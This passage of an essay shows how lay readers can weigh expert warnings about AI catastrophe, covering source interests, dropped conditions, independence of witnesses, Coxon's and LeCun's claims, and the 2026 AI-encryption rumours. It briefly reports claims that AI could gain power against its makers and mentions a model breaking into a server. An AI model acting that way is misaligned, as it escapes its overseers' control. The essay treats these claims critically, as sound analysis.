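Arguments are also harder to use in judging a source when the danger has not occurred. Goldman accepts that novices usually can't judge an expert's technical premises, but suggests they can sometimes judge the debate by noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He warns that a quick, polished answer may only show practice at debating. In a dispute about a drug, a clinical trial can eventually show that a polished answer is wrong. There is no such test for Nate Soares's claim that a superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine.

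Credentials show that someone has mastered a field's existing knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton's and Yann LeCun's credentials are good evidence that they understand neural networks, but not that they can predict how a superintelligence would behave, because no one has had one to study.

Evidence about a source's interests is the most useful kind, because a reader can look up who pays the source whether or not the danger ever occurs. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He adds that a whole field can share a bias, for instance by overstating its results to outsiders to attract funding, and that novices will find this very hard to detect. Such a bias could exist among AI companies, and also among researchers whose grants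 depend on AI being dangerous.

### When "if" becomes "when"

An honest expert can still mislead people by letting a condition drop out of an argument. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized ethical writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement for this. Writers would start with a bare possibility, such as machines that connect to the brain, and go on to consequences that seemed to demand immediate attention. By the end, the possibility looked like something already on its way. Nordmann also thought that people have a limited supply of ethical concern and shouldn't use it on incredible futures.

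AI forecasts can also mislead when they are quoted without their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. A reader who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance would put the overall risk at about 4.4%, less than half the 10% they would see if the condition were left out.

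Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who then worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientists would get no ethical guidance until a technology had arrived, when it might be too late to change course. She thought ethicists should ask where their attention would do the most good, and that they should sometimes focus on an unlikely event with very high stakes.

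Roache is right that people can prepare for something without believing it will happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance. But her approach still requires writers to keep the "if" in their claims, as Nordmann wanted, because nobody can decide how much attention a danger deserves without some idea of how likely its conditions are.

### A procedure

A reader with an hour and no technical training can get quite far with six steps:

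1. **Split the claim into parts.** Separate what the speaker says about present systems, future systems, the route to disaster, its probability and its date. A speaker may have good evidence for one part and none for another.
2. **Separate first-hand knowledge from conjecture.** An engineer who watched a model break into a server is a witness to the break-in, but not to what a later model will do.
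3. **Find the original document.** Check the date, the exact words and the sentences on either side of the quotation.
4. **Check the interests on every side.** Look at the speaker, the critics and the outlet. An interest is a reason to look for other evidence, not a reason to believe the opposite.
5. **Ask whether the supporters are independent.** Find out whether they reached their view separately or got it from one another.
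6. **Ask what would change the speaker's mind.** Someone who names an observation that would lower their estimate has given everyone else something to watch for.

A reader who follows these steps still needs some knowledge of the subject. A novice may not be able to tell whether the test a speaker proposes is hard, or whether two researchers at different companies trained under the same person.

### Three witnesses or one?

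The number of experts who support a claim can mean very little if they all rely on the same source. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers agree. Similarly, a fourth person who repeats a rumour adds no evidence if all four heard it from one source.

Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second expert's agreement adds evidence. It does so only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she is equally likely to agree in both cases, her agreement adds no evidence, even if she sometimes disagrees with him.

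Suppose a reader gives a warning a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19, and considers each witness reliable enough to double those odds.

| Who supports the warning | Odds afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One witness | 2 to 19 | about 9.5% |
| Three witnesses who all repeat one source | 2 to 19 | about 9.5% |
| Three independent witnesses | 8 to 19 | about 30% |

Real experts usually fall between the last two rows. A second researcher may have learned of the danger from the first, then checked the argument and found no mistakes. Goldman counts the second researcher's agreement as partly independent, because that researcher could have caught an error. If the second and third witnesses each multiplied the odds by 1.3 instead of 2, the reader's belief would end up at about 15%.

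The same arithmetic applies when critics dismiss a danger. If three independent critics each halved the odds, a reader's 5% belief in the danger would fall to about 0.7%. If all three had taken their argument from the same essay, it would fall only to about 2.6%, because the odds would be halved just once.

### Hearing only from the person who resigns

News about AI companies also overrepresents worried employees, because those who resign with a warning make headlines more often than those who keep working without much worry.

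Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 2,000 employees. Each has a 0.2% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if AI is fairly safe, and a 0.4% chance if it is very dangerous. If a reader picked one employee in advance and that person then resigned with a warning, the reader should double their odds that AI is very dangerous. But the chance of at least one such resignation is 98% if AI is fairly safe and almost 100% if it is very dangerous, so learning that somebody has resigned should hardly change the reader's mind. The total number of resignations would be more informative, since the reader should expect about four if AI is fairly safe and eight if it is very dangerous.

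The other employees' silence is also hard to interpret. Some are presumably not worried, while others may be worried but keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares. The most frightened people may never have applied to work there. A confidential survey of everyone at the company would be much better evidence than any resignation.

### Coxon's claims

Jacob Coxon's thread contained at least three claims that deserve separate verdicts.

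LBC quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but that "I hear the same people express fear privately." He was well placed to know what his colleagues believe, and this is first-hand testimony, although he named nobody. His colleague Samuel Marks then wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. Evan Hubinger agreed.

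There is good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone. It doesn't matter much for this claim that all three men worked there, because Marks and Hubinger have firsthand knowledge of their own beliefs. Their replies also partly address the worry that we hear only from people who leave.

But Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", which covers thousands of people at many companies. His colleagues' replies can't support a claim that broad, and AI Impacts' surveys suggest that researchers disagree widely. The word "could" also makes the claim easier to satisfy, since someone who puts the chance at 1% believes that AI could kill us all.

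He gives much less evidence for how a catastrophe would happen. According to LBC, he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power ...". The July attack on Hugging Face supports a weaker version of the hacking claim. It is still conjecture that a system would gain power and resources against its makers' wishes, and the thread doesn't explain how that would lead to human extinction.

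On this claim, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks should count as much less than three independent witnesses. They worked for the same company, probably saw many of the same internal results and may well have discussed them. A reader who doubled the odds three times would be making the mistake shown in the table.

The date is the weakest part of Coxon's prediction, because no one can observe in advance when a superintelligence will exist. Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade. Marks wrote that it could happen "in the next few years" and Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten, so neither colleague put a probability on that deadline.

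Coxon's other date, the end of 2027, is soon enough for readers to check, but he said only that things "could" be out of control by then, so it won't prove him wrong if nothing happens. An interviewer could have asked him what he expected to see by then if he was right, and whether he would become less worried if he didn't see it.

### A confident dismissal

In June 2023 Yann LeCun told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Both the fears and his confidence that they are wrong rest on forecasts, and his view can be split into parts, like Coxon's.

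On the technical side, LeCun thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. He is as well placed as anyone to judge their design, but his record on their limits is mixed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. One wrong prediction doesn't refute his broader view, but it is a reason not to accept that view on his authority alone.

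LeCun also expects that developers who found a system to be unsafe would not build it. That is a prediction about how companies behave under competitive pressure, and his knowledge of neural networks gives him no special insight into it. In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, as LeCun would have expected. But OpenAI's researchers did not notice the July attack while it was happening, and developers can't hold back a system if they don't know it is unsafe.

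It is also hard to say what would change his mind. A language model that could do nearly any office job as well as a person ought to count against his view, but companies now combine language models with other methods, so he could attribute its success to those methods. Critics should press him on this for the same reason that interviewers should have pressed Coxon.

A sceptic can also make a more limited claim. A December 2026 column on TechCentral.ie dismisses most talk of AI doom as worthless, but its author writes only that he has "not seen any convincing evidence" that superintelligent AI will wipe out life, and adds that he doesn't work in AI. He thinks companies use doom as a selling point, but he denies that this makes every prediction propaganda, and he takes warnings about cybersecurity seriously. A reader can believe that he hasn't seen convincing evidence without concluding that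 the danger is small, because a columnist outside the industry might not have seen such evidence even if it existed.

### The warnings about encryption

In late November 2026, people who could not show their evidence began to warn that AI might soon break the encryption that protects banks, governments and private messages. Nobody had reported AI doing this, so this danger had not occurred either. But a claim to have broken a code is far easier to test than a claim about extinction.

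According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the Guardian reported on 28 November that AI companies were withholding discoveries that could undermine encryption within months. One of the Guardian's main sources was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that he had heard of a possible fast method for factoring large numbers, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to make them. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure because factoring is difficult.

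Aaronson was "virtually certain", based on second-hand information, that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had found something important. He was far less certain what it was, and he warned people not to draw conclusions before they saw the results.

Charles Guillemet, technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard similar accounts. His statement may not be independent confirmation, because the two men may have heard them from the same people. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had less evidence. According to Ynet, he told the BBC that nobody was talking about the problem at the heart of encryption, and that some people wondered whether this was because someone had solved it. The silence isn't evidence of a solution, because companies would be just as quiet if nobody had found one.

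The rumoured news could also have been good. Ynet mentions that AI might have proved that no shortcut exists, which would show that encryption is safer than people thought.

Anthropic then published a finding that outsiders could examine. On 30 November it announced a theoretical advance against some forms of post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. Gongora points out in *Digital security* that using the advance would take an extraordinarily powerful quantum computer, which nobody has. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that a group that reviews cryptographic research considered such threats largely hypothetical for now.

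In July, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, so outsiders could also assess that work, which they can't do with a rumour. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two results to be very different in quality, but added that specialists in each area might disagree with him.

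On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and spies on those of other countries, confirmed part of the rumour. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA also said recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

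ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* told readers that the agencies could not agree, although the NSA had signed both statements. The statements are compatible, because a threat to some systems can be significant without being immediate or widespread. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that they were "answering different questions". Spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, so a future decryption method already matters for data that must stay secret for a long time.

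Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter the same day saying they "strongly support" the government's advice to move to post-quantum methods, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story. Companies can support that advice without vouching for a discovery, so the letter shouldn't count as eight confirmations that AI has broken any encryption.

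Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, one of the signatories, went further. He said he had received a briefing but couldn't share the details. When someone asked what the problem affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", Gongora reports. Prince is a better witness than Guillemet because he had heard from the companies themselves. But his company sells internet security, and he was telling people what to assume as a precaution, which is weaker than saying that anyone has broken either system.

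The NSA's statement is good evidence that the companies had made real discoveries, because the agency employs expert codebreakers and the companies had disclosed the discoveries to the government. It is poor evidence, however, that RSA had been broken. ITPro notes that Anthropic's published finding concerned the newer methods, so the NSA and Prince may have been referring to something else.

A company that could factor large numbers quickly could easily prove it without revealing its method. In a public challenge that began in 1991, RSA's makers published a list of large numbers for people to factor. The company could publish the factors of a number on the list that no one else had factored, and anyone could check them by multiplying. The lack of such a demonstration proves little, because a discovery that was only theoretical would not allow one, and a company might hold back for fear of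 causing panic.

Organisations could act without settling any of this. The US government had already advised them in June to speed up their upgrades because of quantum computers, and the same upgrades would help if AI had weakened the older methods. Coxon's warning is harder to act on without first deciding whether it is right, because a long halt to AI development would be far more expensive, and there would be much less reason for it if he were wrong.

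### What reporters and officials can do

Few readers will go through six steps for every article, so the people who pass warnings on have to do much of the work. When they quote a percentage, they need to say what event it refers to, by what date, and whose estimate it is. A reporter could write, "Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans by 2036 above 10%, but considers the risk from today's models low." That one sentence would have prevented several of the mistakes in the coverage of Coxon.

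Reporters should disclose the interests of everyone they quote, including critics and specialists who seem independent. Gongora, who works at De Montfort University, mentions in his article that a colleague there has been developing encryption technology, so readers can allow for that when he urges organisations to upgrade. ITPro gave Povolny's job title at Exabeam, but many readers won't know that the company sells security software.

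Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers when the evidence favours one side. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that 53% of a sample of articles about global warming in four American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists overwhelmingly blamed humans. Similarly, a reporter covering the Hugging Face attack doesn't need to quote someone who denies it happened. Experts do disagree about the chance of human extinction from AI, but quoting one believer and one sceptic still gives a poor picture of that disagreement, because many researchers hold views in between. Reporting the spread of estimates in a large survey, such as AI Impacts', would be more accurate.

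Qualifications tend to disappear from headlines first. Ynet's headline about encryption mentioned worldwide chaos, but the article quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying that a breakthrough would not necessarily cause widespread chaos straight away. Editors can't fit every caveat into a headline, but they can avoid headlines that their own articles contradict.

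Officials have the same duties, and their words carry more weight because people assume they have seen secret evidence. The NSA could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining in one document that the discoveries affected some systems, that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and that data stolen today might become readable later. When officials can't publish the evidence, they can say who has examined it, what remains secret and when they expect to release more. They could also let outside cryptographers study the discoveries in confidence and publish their conclusions.
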